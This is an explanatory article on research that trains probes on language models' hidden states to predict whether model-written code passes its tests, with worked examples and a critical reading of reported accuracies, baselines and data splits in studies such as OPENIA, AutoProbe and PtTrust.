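# Predicting bugs in model-written code from the model's internal states

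## Hidden states, probes and test results as labels

Large language models write a growing share of software, and some of their code is wrong in ways that a quick reading does not reveal. Programmers usually check code by running it against tests. A newer line of research tries to predict the test results without running the code. It uses a small classifier, called a probe, that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally as it writes or reads the code. Nearly all of this work dates from 2025 and 2026. It uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders cannot read the internal numbers of other models. Most of the models studied are far smaller than the strongest commercial ones.

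One exercise in HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, is to write a function that returns the sum of the odd values at even positions in a list of numbers. Positions count from zero, so the answer for [5, 8, 7, 1] is 5 + 7 = 12. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) reprints a function that a language model wrote for this exercise. The function reads well, with a sensible variable name and a correct test for oddness. But its loop starts at position 1 and moves in steps of two, so it visits the odd positions and returns 1 for the same list.

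In an earlier paper, Ribeiro and other co-authors computed a score from a model's internal states for this function and for the benchmark's own solution, without running any tests. The correct program scored higher, so the internal states gave some indication of the fault. One pair is weak evidence, because random guessing would get half of such comparisons right. Finding out whether there is a real signal requires many programs and a precise definition of "correct", and it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion.

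### Hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be short words, fragments of longer ones, or, in code, brackets, operators and pieces of variable names. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. Every combination of token and layer has its own hidden state, so anyone using hidden states has to choose which tokens and layers to take them from.

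Code Llama-7B, an open-weight coding model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each token. A 200-token function therefore has 6,400 hidden states, or about 26 million numbers.

In models of this type, a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The state at the end of a program can therefore reflect the whole program, while the state at the end of the prompt can't reflect any of the code, because the model hasn't written it yet. To produce text, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and converts the results into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A linear probe does the same kind of calculation, but it has a single output and predicts something other than the next token.

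### The probe

The commonest probe in this literature is logistic regression. It takes a hidden state h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector of weights with as many entries as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the program is correct. For example, if a toy hidden state has two entries, h = (1, 0.2), and w = (1.5, −2) and b = −0.1, then w·h + b = 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.0, and p is about 0.73. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model's own weights, until p is high for programs labeled "correct" and low for the rest.

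Unlike in the toy example, real hidden states often have more dimensions than the study has examples. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained probes on vectors with 2,560 entries from 444 programming tasks. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training examples perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random, so a perfect fit to the training data isn't evidence that the hidden states encode correctness. To guard against this, Di Cicco put every dimension on the same scale, then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the axes along which data vary most, and kept the axes that held 95% of the variance. He also penalized large weights in the regression. He fitted the scaling, the axes and the regression on 80% of the tasks, tested the probe on the other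 20%, and repeated this over 50 random splits.

Some probes are nonlinear. The one in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Such a network can detect patterns that no single direction in the hidden states represents, but this makes it harder to tell whether the information was already there in plain form or the network computed it. Both kinds of probe take little compute to run, and Bui and colleagues report 0.6 milliseconds per program.

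### Directions from pairs of programs

A score can also be computed without a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues compare two methods for turning pairs of programs into a single vector v, a candidate correctness direction. Each pair contains one correct and one failing program for the same task.

The mean difference is v = (average hidden state of the correct programs) − (average hidden state of the failing programs). The principal-component method takes the difference between the hidden states in each pair, subtracts the average difference, and finds the axis along which the results vary most. That axis has no built-in sign, so a majority vote over labelled examples decides which end counts as "correct". With either method, a new program's score is the projection of its hidden state h onto the direction v, (h·v)/‖v‖, and a higher score should mean the program is more likely to be correct.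 The score can rank several candidates, which is enough to choose the best one, but it is not a probability.

The recipes can give very different directions. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, one tracking program length and one tracking correctness, and four pairs gave the differences (4, 1), (−4, 1), (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The correct program is always one unit higher on correctness, but it is longer than its partner in two pairs and shorter in the other two. The mean difference is (0, 1), which tracks only correctness. The first principal component is (1, 0), which tracks only length, because the differences vary only in length. If the correct program were longer in every pair, with differences (4, 1), (4, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 1), the mean difference would be (3.5, 1), which is mostly length.

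Real pairs have many such incidental differences. In the exercise on odd values, the benchmark's solution is a single line with a list comprehension, while the model's attempt is a loop with a running total. The two programs also use different variable names and check for oddness in different ways. Any of these differences can end up in v.

### When to read the state

The last token of the prompt is the earliest point at which the model has read the whole task. Di Cicco probes the hidden state there, and *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses security probes at the same point. Because the state is identical for every program the model might sample from that prompt, a pre-generation probe can predict how an attempt is likely to go but cannot tell one attempt from another.

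A model computes new hidden states for each token it generates. Bui and colleagues tried the states at the first token of the model's answer and at the first token of the code inside it. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) saved the states at every fifth token over entire runs of coding agents, which let a model read files, edit them and run tests over dozens of steps.

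The last code token is a natural place to judge finished code because the model has processed the whole program by then. Klassert's (2026) master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested models that take in the sequence of hidden states from all the program's tokens and found no consistent gain over reading a single token.

The remaining option is to put finished code into a new prompt and read the hidden states as the model processes it. Ribeiro and colleagues do this with prompts that range from just the task and code to an explicit instruction to consider how correct the code is. They read either the last token or an average over the response tokens. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) ask the model for a one-word answer on whether the implementation is correct, and read the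 hidden state that produces the answer. They also read the last prompt token and the last code token from the original generation, so they can compare these positions on the same programs.

Hidden states from the prompt, from generation and from the last code token are recorded while the model writes its own code. In a re-reading, the model processes finished code, which may instead come from a person, another model or a tool that plants bugs on purpose. The score for the odd-values function came from a re-reading, so it is evidence about a model reading a finished faulty program. It does not show whether the same information was present when the mistake was made.

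### What counts as correct

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels define, and the weakest label in use is whether the program parses or compiles. Klassert distinguishes code that is invalid or will not run from code that runs but does something other than what the task asked. The parsing label catches only some faults of the first kind. Most faults are of the second kind, at least in the one breakdown that Bui and colleagues give, where 825 of 996 failing HumanEval programs ran and then failed a test's check on their behaviour. Only 36 failed because of an undefined name and 33 because of a type error.

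The main label, the pass label, is 1 if a program c passes every test in a test suite T, and 0 otherwise. Silva and colleagues add two labels for programs under repair. The first is 1 if fewer tests fail now than at the start of the task, and the second is 1 if any test that used to pass now fails. For security, *Minimal Prompt Perturbations* uses one label for whether a program works and another for whether it both works and avoids a particular weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws.

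Each of these labels is a proxy. Campos and colleagues point out that benchmark tests can miss errors, and Bui and colleagues name weak tests as a threat to their "correct" label in particular. A failed test usually points to a specific wrong behaviour, but a program can pass every test and still have a bug that none of them checks for. The pass label also doesn't measure how badly a program fails, since one that fails on a single rare input gets the same 0 as one that crashes on its first line. A security label covers only the weakness it tests for.

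These are the benchmarks that supply most of the tasks and tests, with the sizes that the studies used:

- HumanEval: 164 short, self-contained Python problems.
- MBPP: 500 standalone Python problems of a similar kind.
- BigCodeBench: 1,140 more practical Python tasks that call libraries such as numpy and pandas.
- LiveCodeBench: algorithmic problems from programming contests, of which most studies use a few hundred.
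- DevEval: 1,825 tasks that ask for a function inside an existing code repository.
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 software-engineering tasks in real, mostly Python, codebases, which an agent has to edit.
- SWE-bench Pro: 731 tasks of the same sort, in several programming languages.

### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe when one label is much more common than the other, as is often the case. When Bui and colleagues had DeepSeek Coder-1.3B, a small open-weight model, attempt the DevEval tasks, 2,092 of its programs passed and 15,237 failed. A probe that ignored the hidden states and labeled every program faulty would be right 88% of the time.

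The usual remedy is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn passing program scores above a randomly drawn failing one. Suppose a probe gives three passing programs the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failing programs the scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a passing program with a failing one, and the passing program scores higher in all of them except the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

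The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It would be the same if the five scores were 0.09, 0.07, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02, even though those would not be sensible probabilities. An AUC computed over programs from many tasks can also be high just because the probe separates hard tasks from easy ones.

Some studies report other measures. Bui and colleagues report accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that should be flagged) and recall (the share of items that should be flagged that actually are). Ribeiro and colleagues report selection accuracy, the share of tasks for which the probe scores the correct program highest among four candidates, so guessing gives 25%.

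### Keeping the test honest

Researchers usually sample several programs per task, often ten, which can inflate a probe's test score if programs from the same task appear in both the training and test data. If the model fails a task all ten times, and eight of those programs are used for training and two for testing, the probe can learn to associate this task's hidden states with failure. It will then classify the two test programs correctly without having learned anything about code. Splitting the data by task prevents this, because all programs for one task fall on the same side. Campos and colleagues put 60% of the tasks into training, 20% into validation and 20% into testing. Silva and colleagues do the same for agents, with up to ten runs per task. Di Cicco avoids the problem by keeping one program per task.

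Translations of a task count as the same task when data is split into training and test sets. Campos and colleagues keep the Python, C++ and Java versions of each problem on the same side of the split. Bui and colleagues also test transfer between languages, training on all but one language in a multilingual HumanEval, but they don't describe separating tasks this way. Some of the success they report on this test could come from recognising tasks already seen in another language.

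The layer also needs to be chosen without using the test data, because the layer with the best test score out of dozens will look good partly by luck. Di Cicco chooses it using only the training portion of each split, and Ribeiro and colleagues use a separate set of validation tasks.

Another check is to shuffle the labels at random and retrain the probe. Hidden states cannot predict random labels on unseen tasks, so the AUC should drop to 0.5. If it does not, the set-up is leaking information. When Silva and colleagues ran this control, their probes' AUC fell to 0.50.

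Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a similar idea to study grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task gave each word type a random label, so a probe could do well only by learning the arbitrary assignment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

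Such a control is fairly easy to pass. A probe that only detected prompt length would also pass if length correlated with failure. A successful probe shows that someone with labels can read the information out, but not that the model uses it.

### From truthfulness to code

Alain and Bengio proposed probes for neural networks in general in 2016, before today's language models existed. Hewitt and Liang quote Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) cites early work on code models by Troshin and Chirkova, from 2022, on whether such models capture syntax, information about identifiers, and the equivalence of two programs. That work concerned what a model represents about a piece of code, not whether the model's own code would run correctly.

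The interest in correctness came from research on natural language. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied whether models can judge their own answers and predict which questions they can answer. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) described linear structure in models' hidden states for true and false statements. Many of the techniques used for code, including the paired examples and the principal-component method, come from this period.

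Bui and colleagues applied the approach to generated code in January 2025 and knew of no earlier work that had used internal representations to assess it. Code is more practical to label than trivia or free text because a test suite can produce thousands of labels without a human judge. Ribeiro's earlier paper, which derived directions from pairs of programs, followed at the end of 2025, and by mid-2026 Silva and colleagues were probing agents working on whole repositories.

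## Predicting test results from the states behind finished code

OPENIA, a method from Bui and colleagues, follows steps typical of work on finished code. A code model writes several solutions to each task in a benchmark, and the researchers save some of its hidden states as it writes. They run the benchmark's tests to label each solution as passing or failing, then train a probe to predict that label from the saved states. The probe can then score new programs from the same model without any tests.

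The study covered five open-weight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters: two sizes of DeepSeek Coder, two of Code Llama, and Magicoder-7B. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in HumanEval, MBPP and DevEval. For the main results, the probe used the last layer's internal state at the last token of the model's answer. That token isn't always part of the program, because the models often add a few sentences of explanation after the code.

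In one test, Bui and colleagues train the probe on MBPP and use it to score programs from HumanEval. In another, they use a single benchmark, training on 90% of the tasks and testing on the other 10%, so the ten solutions to a task are all in the training set or all in the test set. They don't say how they divided the programs in DevEval, and a split that put solutions to the same task in both sets would inflate the results.

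### Accuracy and class balance

For comparison, Bui and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on vectors from CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two language models for code that process only the finished program. They also tried zero-shot prompting, in which a model gets no training or examples for the task. They asked both the model that wrote the code and o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, whether the code was correct.

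Their summary of the results is an improvement of up to 2X on standalone tasks and up to 3X at repository level. The accuracies look more modest next to the class balance. These are the figures for HumanEval after training on MBPP:

| Model | Same answer for every program | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | OPENIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder-1.3B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek Coder-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
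| Code Llama-7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Code Llama-13B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Magicoder-7B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The "same answer" column shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, calculated from the reported numbers of passing and failing programs. The probe beats this rule by 5 to 13 points for three models but falls well short of it for DeepSeek Coder-6.7B and Magicoder, whose programs mostly pass.

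The probe may still have found a signal in those two models. Accuracy depends on a cut-off, and a probe that ranks programs well can have its cut-off in the wrong place for a new benchmark. The AUC would show whether this happened, but Bui and colleagues don't report it. They attribute the weak transfer to the different wording of the prompts in MBPP and HumanEval. In a preliminary experiment, training on a mix of prompts raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.72.

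On DevEval most programs fail, so the constant answer is "fails". Each cell here gives accuracy and then weighted F1, which is the F1 for each label averaged in proportion to how common the label is:

| Model | Always "fails" | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | OPENIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder-1.3B | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.83 |
| DeepSeek Coder-6.7B | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.73 |
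| Code Llama-7B | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Code Llama-13B | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| Magicoder-7B | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.73 |

The "always fails" figures are calculated from all of DevEval, and the balance of passes and failures in the test portion may differ by a few points. The probe's accuracy is never more than about a point above this baseline. Its weighted F1 is 1 to 9 points higher, so it does identify some of the programs that pass.

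The 3X claim compares DeepSeek Coder-1.3B's F1 of 0.27 when judging its own code with the probe's 0.83, but always answering "fails" gets 0.82. The 2X claim also relies on a weak baseline. Magicoder judged its own HumanEval programs with an accuracy of 0.27, which is also the share of them that failed, and its precision and F1 match those from answering "incorrect" every time. The probe's accuracy was about double that, at 0.56, but always answering "correct" would have given 0.73.

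The results within a single benchmark are more convincing. The probe's accuracy was 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.64 to 0.75 for CodeBERT and 0.66 to 0.70 for CodeT5+. But the test sets are small (a tenth of each benchmark, or 50 tasks for MBPP and 16 for HumanEval), and the ten solutions to each task are far from independent.

Programs with an index out of range were harder to detect than those that failed an assertion, with an F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.82. Bui and colleagues suggest this is because index errors depend on the input, whereas an undefined name is visible in the code itself. But they had only 19 index errors, so the gap may be due to chance.

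Bui and colleagues also used the probe to choose among several solutions to the same task. In the within-benchmark test, picking the solution it scored highest raised the share of tasks solved from 63% to 67% for DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, from 51% to 57% for Code Llama-7B, and from 69% to 73% for Magicoder. The gains were 1 to 3 points on HumanEval and DevEval. These gains are small, but they can't come from class balance or from recognising hard tasks, because the candidates all answer the same prompt.

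### Classifiers that see only the code

To show that hidden states carry information beyond the text, a probe on them has to beat a classifier given only the text. OPENIA's probe usually beats CodeBERT and CodeT5+, but the comparison favours the probe because those classifiers are given only the finished program, while the hidden states also depend on the task description.

*Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a bug that is hard to detect from the code alone. An MBPP task asks for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. Code Llama, DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder all wrote nearly the same nested loop, which checks whether the number is the *sum* of two squares. The code is reasonable for that other task, and only the function's name, `dif_Square`,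 indicates that it's wrong for this one.

So part of the probe's lead may come from having the prompt. A fairer baseline would give the text classifier the task as well, and o4-mini, used as a judge, comes closest to that. It reached an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97 on the same HumanEval programs where OPENIA got 0.56 to 0.69. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so o4-mini's training data may include its problems and solutions. On DevEval, o4-mini's accuracy fell to between 0.70 and 0.87 and its lead disappeared. Vu and colleagues attribute the drop to missing context, since the function under review often depends on other files.

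Still, the HumanEval result shows that a strong enough text classifier can recover most of the relevant information from the text. When a probe beats CodeT5+, the reason may only be that the larger model's states summarize the text better. The larger model already computes those states while it writes, so training the OPENIA probe took about a minute. The CodeBERT and CodeT5+ classifiers took about 83 minutes, nearly all of it spent computing vectors.

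### Choosing layers and tokens automatically

Probes sometimes work better on a layer or token other than the last. On standalone tasks, Bui and colleagues got their best results from layer 16 of Code Llama-7B, layer 20 of DeepSeek Coder-6.7B and layer 28 of Magicoder, each of which has 32 layers. At the last layer, F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.75 in Code Llama depending on the token, and from 0.74 to 0.78 in Magicoder. The tokens they compared include the first token of the answer, which comes before the code, so the probe may be partly detecting hard tasks rather than faulty programs.

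Vu and colleagues built AutoProbe to make the choice part of the training. It takes the states at four tokens (the first and last of the answer, and the first and last of the code) from layers at regular intervals. Taking every fourth layer of a 32-layer model, for example, gives 32 states per program. AutoProbe then computes a weight for each state h:

α(h) = exp(w·h) / (sum of exp(w·h′) over all the sampled states h′).

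AutoProbe learns the vector w together with the classifier and uses the same w for every program, but the weights also depend on the states, so they can differ between programs. The weights add up to 1. If there were only two states, with w·h equal to 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. AutoProbe multiplies each state by its weight and combines the results into a single vector for the classifier. Every sampled state contributes at least a little, so AutoProbe doesn't strictly select states.

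In a test on MBPP programs by Code Gemma-7B, AutoProbe's accuracy was 0.70 when it weighted the states equally and 0.76 when it learned the weights. Accuracy rose to 0.79 when it combined the weighted states by taking the largest value in each dimension. Using all the tokens gave a lower F1 than using the four tokens, and needed up to 300 GB of memory. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about equally well as the final classifier (0.77 and 0.76), so the gain seems to come from the choice of states.

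Across six models, AutoProbe's average accuracy on HumanEval after training on MBPP was about 4 points higher than OPENIA's. Most of the difference came from Magicoder, where AutoProbe scored 0.69 and OPENIA 0.56, but always answering "correct" would have scored 0.73. AutoProbe's average accuracy on DevEval was 0.82, the same as always answering "fails" would get. For Code Gemma-7B, its accuracy of 0.84 and F1 of 0.77 match the scores for always answering "fails" on a test set with 84% failures, so the probe may have learned little more than to give that answer.

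The signal is easier to see with a more balanced label. Vu and colleagues also trained AutoProbe to predict whether a program runs in the Python interpreter at all. On DevEval, 34% to 47% of programs do, depending on the model that wrote them. For five of the six models, AutoProbe was 5 to 11 points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. For every model, it beat the better of the two text classifiers by 4 to 8 points.

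Vu and colleagues tested transfer between programming languages on a multilingual HumanEval, training on all the languages but one. The average F1 on the held-out language was 0.80 for AutoProbe, 0.76 for OPENIA, 0.68 for CodeT5+ and 0.61 for CodeBERT. But the languages share the same underlying tasks, and Vu and colleagues don't describe separating the training tasks from the test tasks. The result suggests that the signal doesn't depend much on syntax, but it is weaker evidence that the signal transfers to new problems.

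Transfer between models was worse. Vu and colleagues used three models whose hidden states have the same number of layers and dimensions, trained AutoProbe on two of them, and tested it on the third. The F1 for Code Llama was 0.52, compared with 0.77 when AutoProbe was trained on Code Llama's own states. By the same comparison, the F1 fell from about 0.78 to 0.68 for Magicoder and from 0.73 to 0.66 for DeepSeek Coder. This isn't surprising, since two separately trained models may use different directions for the same information. The paper's title calls the method "model-agnostic", and the same recipe works for different models, but each model needs its own labeled programs.

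### Finding the fault inside the program

A programmer who learns that a 60-line function probably fails still has to find the mistake. Predicting whether a program fails is a different task from locating the fault, and a method can be good at one and poor at the other.

*Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ranks the lines of a program already known to be wrong. Its framework, PtTrust, reads the hidden state at the newline token that ends each line, from a fairly early layer. It first trains a sparse autoencoder on about 280,000 of these states, which is a network that rebuilds each state from a small number of active features. An extra term in the training objective pushes the features of correct and faulty lines apart, using known bugs and artificial ones made by swapping or deleting lines. PtTrust then trains a small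 classifier on just 368 labeled Python examples to rank lines.

The test measures how much of the faulty code lies in the top-ranked lines. On translation between Python and Java, the line PtTrust ranked highest contained 22% of the faulty tokens in Code Llama-34B's programs. The figure was 14% for a probe trained directly on the raw states and 4% for ranking lines by the model's own token probabilities. But on Java repair tasks, the token probabilities did better than PtTrust for one of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (25% against 19%).

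The line labels are also somewhat unreliable. GPT-4o marked the faulty lines for most of the data, and Huang and colleagues checked the marks by having GPT-4o repair the program. They reviewed by hand a sample of the cases where the repair failed, and about a fifth of those labels were wrong.

PtTrust was much weaker at judging whether a whole program was wrong. Its accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.63 on the editing and translation tasks, and in three of those six cases, always giving the same answer would have been more accurate. So the same features can help rank lines within a failing program while giving almost no help in deciding whether the program fails.

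Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, assign a probability to each token and line of programs that may or may not be correct. In one example, GPT-4o had to write code that rotates the digits of a number, or reverses them if the shift is larger than the number of digits. Its solution had one wrong token, ">=" instead of ">".

To label such cases, Gros and Devanbu gave two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, the failing tests and any reference solution, and asked them to repair each failing program with as few changes as possible. They kept the smallest repair that passed every test, or used the reference solution if neither model produced a passing repair. A token counts as faulty if the repair changes it or inserts something just before it.

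This works best for programs that are almost correct. The models' repairs changed 16% of the tokens in GPT-4o's failing HumanEval programs but 46% in its failing LiveCodeBench programs, where it makes less sense to speak of a fault in one place.

The probe reduces each token's hidden state to 32 numbers, takes the largest value of each number across the tokens being scored, and applies logistic regression. It can therefore give a probability for a token, a line or a whole program. Gros and Devanbu evaluate these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They report a skill score, which is the relative improvement in Brier score over always predicting the base rate. If 30% of lines need a change, always predicting 30% gives a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and a skill score of 0.2 means the probe's Brier score is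 20% lower, at 0.168.

A probe on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a line-level skill score of 0.22 on GPT-4o's code and 0.33 on Qwen's own code after a simple rescaling of the probabilities. The AUCs were 0.78 and 0.83, respectively.

These pooled figures mix the two predictions. For example, a probe might give every line of a correct ten-line program a score of 0.9 and every line of a ten-line program with four faulty lines a score of 0.3. The 16 good lines and 4 faulty ones form 64 pairs. The good line scores higher in 40 of them, and the other 24 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is 52/64, or 0.81, even though the probe can't tell the faulty lines from the good ones in the failing program. Only a comparison of lines within the same failing program, like the one Huang and colleagues made, separately measures the ability a programmer would need to find the fault.

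### Does it matter who wrote the code?

GPT-4o's hidden states aren't public, so Gros and Devanbu had to probe other models as they processed its code. They used the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, then repeated the experiment on code the 7B model had written. This gives a better text-only comparison than CodeBERT. If a model's states contain information about its own code that can't be recovered from the text, the 7B probe's lead over the 0.5B probe should be unusually large on the 7B model's own programs.

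Model size made little difference when the training data included all the datasets. Moving from the 0.5B to the 7B model raised the line-level AUC from 0.76 to 0.78 on GPT-4o's code. On code written by the 7B model, the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.83, so the smaller model did almost as well as the one that wrote the code.

The results change somewhat when Gros and Devanbu train on three datasets and test on the fourth. On its own code, the 7B model beat the small one by 7 AUC points on HumanEval and 5 on MBPP, matched it on LiveCodeBench, and trailed it by 6 on RepoCod, a set of tasks from popular GitHub projects. On GPT-4o's code, it had no lead on any of the four. Having written the code may help a model predict its test results, but the HumanEval result is based on only 51 failing programs, and the RepoCod result is evidence against it.

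Scores also usually fell when testing used a new dataset. On GPT-4o's code, the best line-level skill score fell from 0.22 to 0.08. Some of the original score probably came from telling the datasets apart, because GPT-4o failed 15% of HumanEval tasks and 76% of RepoCod tasks. On RepoCod, the most realistic of the four datasets, the line-level AUC was between 0.57 and 0.66, regardless of which model wrote the code or supplied the states.

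## The internal score compared with token probability and stated confidence

A probe needs access to hidden states and a set of labelled programs. Simpler methods include computing the probability the model assigns to a program's text and asking the model whether the code is correct. If either worked as well as a probe, there would be little reason to read the hidden states.

Token likelihood is the average log-probability that the model assigns to a program's tokens:

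(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L.

Here L is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigns to a token given the prompt and all earlier tokens. Dividing by L keeps long programs from scoring badly just for being long. The score measures how predictable the code is, so renaming a variable changes the score even though the program behaves the same.

An average can also obscure the one token that matters. Suppose a 200-token program has 199 tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.05. The geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.975, which is higher than the 0.97 of a program whose tokens all have probability 0.97. Some researchers therefore use the lowest token probability instead, which is 0.05 for the first program and 0.97 for the second.

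Self-review means asking the model whether a program is correct. The model can state its confidence in words, or a researcher can measure the probability it assigns to "True". The internal score is the projection of a hidden state onto the correctness direction defined earlier. Of these scores, only the internal score requires labelled examples.

Only the projection ranked the correct program first for the HumanEval exercise on odd values at even positions. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Devanbu, Claudio Spiess and Sarah Nadi, 2025) reports that Code Llama-7B assigned a higher likelihood to the faulty loop than to the benchmark's solution, and that the model's stated confidence didn't put the correct program first either. Most of the paper, presented at the software-engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, tests whether this pattern holds over hundreds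 of tasks.

### One correct program among four

Ribeiro and Devanbu tested Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model, and three coding models: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Code Llama-7B and OpenCoder-8B. For each task, they scored four programs, only one of which was correct, and measured selection accuracy.

The correct program was the benchmark's reference solution, and the three wrong ones were other language models' attempts that had failed the tests. For BigCodeBench, the wrong programs came from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model had only one published attempt per task, so only the 457 tasks that all three had failed were usable. HumanEval is easier, so the researchers sampled ten attempts per task from each of three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and kept the 151 tasks with at least three failed attempts.

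To fit the direction, they paired each reference solution with one failing program and used the principal-component method. The fitting prompt contained only the task and the code. In the test prompt, they also told the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code, and they ended the prompt at "The amount of correctness in the code is". In both cases they read the hidden state at the last token. They used 10% of the tasks for fitting (about 46 for BigCodeBench and 15 for HumanEval), 10% for choosing the layer and 80% for testing, and repeated this over ten splits.

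They tried two kinds of self-review. One offers the model seven levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which they map to numbers from −1 to 1 and weight by the probability the model assigns to the words. The other asks whether the code exhibits correctness and uses the probability of "True". The table gives selection accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Model | Token likelihood | Seven levels | True/False | Direction |
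|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 51.1 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | 5.0 | 38.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| BigCodeBench | Code Llama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 50.3 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 6.4 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 56.3 |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 15.3 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 36.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 60.7 |
| HumanEval | Code Llama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 9.9 | 44.0 |

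Ribeiro and Devanbu report that random picks scored 27.5% on BigCodeBench (367 test tasks) and 30.6% on HumanEval (121 test tasks). With test sets this small, chance can explain the differences from the expected 25%.

The direction does best in every row. On BigCodeBench it selects the correct program 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 25% to 41% for the better kind of self-review and 5% to 6% for token likelihood. It beats the next-best score by 13 to 29 points on BigCodeBench and by about 8 to 24 on HumanEval. The result also depends on which tasks supply the pairs, and for Mistral on BigCodeBench the standard deviation across the ten splits is 10.6 points.

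Some of the self-review figures look odd. In the True/False version, Mistral and Code Llama both score exactly 23.7% on BigCodeBench, with no variation across the splits. That could happen if the four programs tied and the evaluation code always picked the one in the same position, in which case the figure doesn't measure the models' judgement. Qwen scores 7% on HumanEval, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so something must be leading it to favour the other programs over the reference solutions.

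### Who wrote the correct program?

Token likelihood has the same problem on BigCodeBench, where it does far worse than guessing. Poor calibration can't explain this, because a score with no information would still pick the right program a quarter of the time. The reference solutions must be systematically less predictable than the wrong programs.

An obvious possible explanation is that the programs have different authors. A strong language model wrote all the wrong programs on BigCodeBench, and another language model will tend to assign such text high probability. The only correct option is the reference solution, which comes from the benchmark. If likelihood mainly measures how much a program resembles a language model's output, it will rank the reference solution last, whether or not the model has information about which programs work.

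The same cue would help the direction. Token likelihood is always higher for the more predictable program, but labelled pairs set the direction's sign, and in every pair from these benchmarks the reference solution is the correct one. A direction that only separated benchmark code from model-written code would therefore score well.

As a rough calculation, suppose the likelihoods of the four programs are independent draws from normal distributions with the same spread, and the reference solution's distribution has a lower mean than the other three. For the reference to be the most likely program only 5% to 6% of the time, its mean must be about 1.1 standard deviations lower. Under these assumptions, always choosing the *least* likely program would be right about 58% of the time, which would match or beat the direction without using any hidden states. Ribeiro and Devanbu don't report results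 for this rule, though they had the numbers to compute them.

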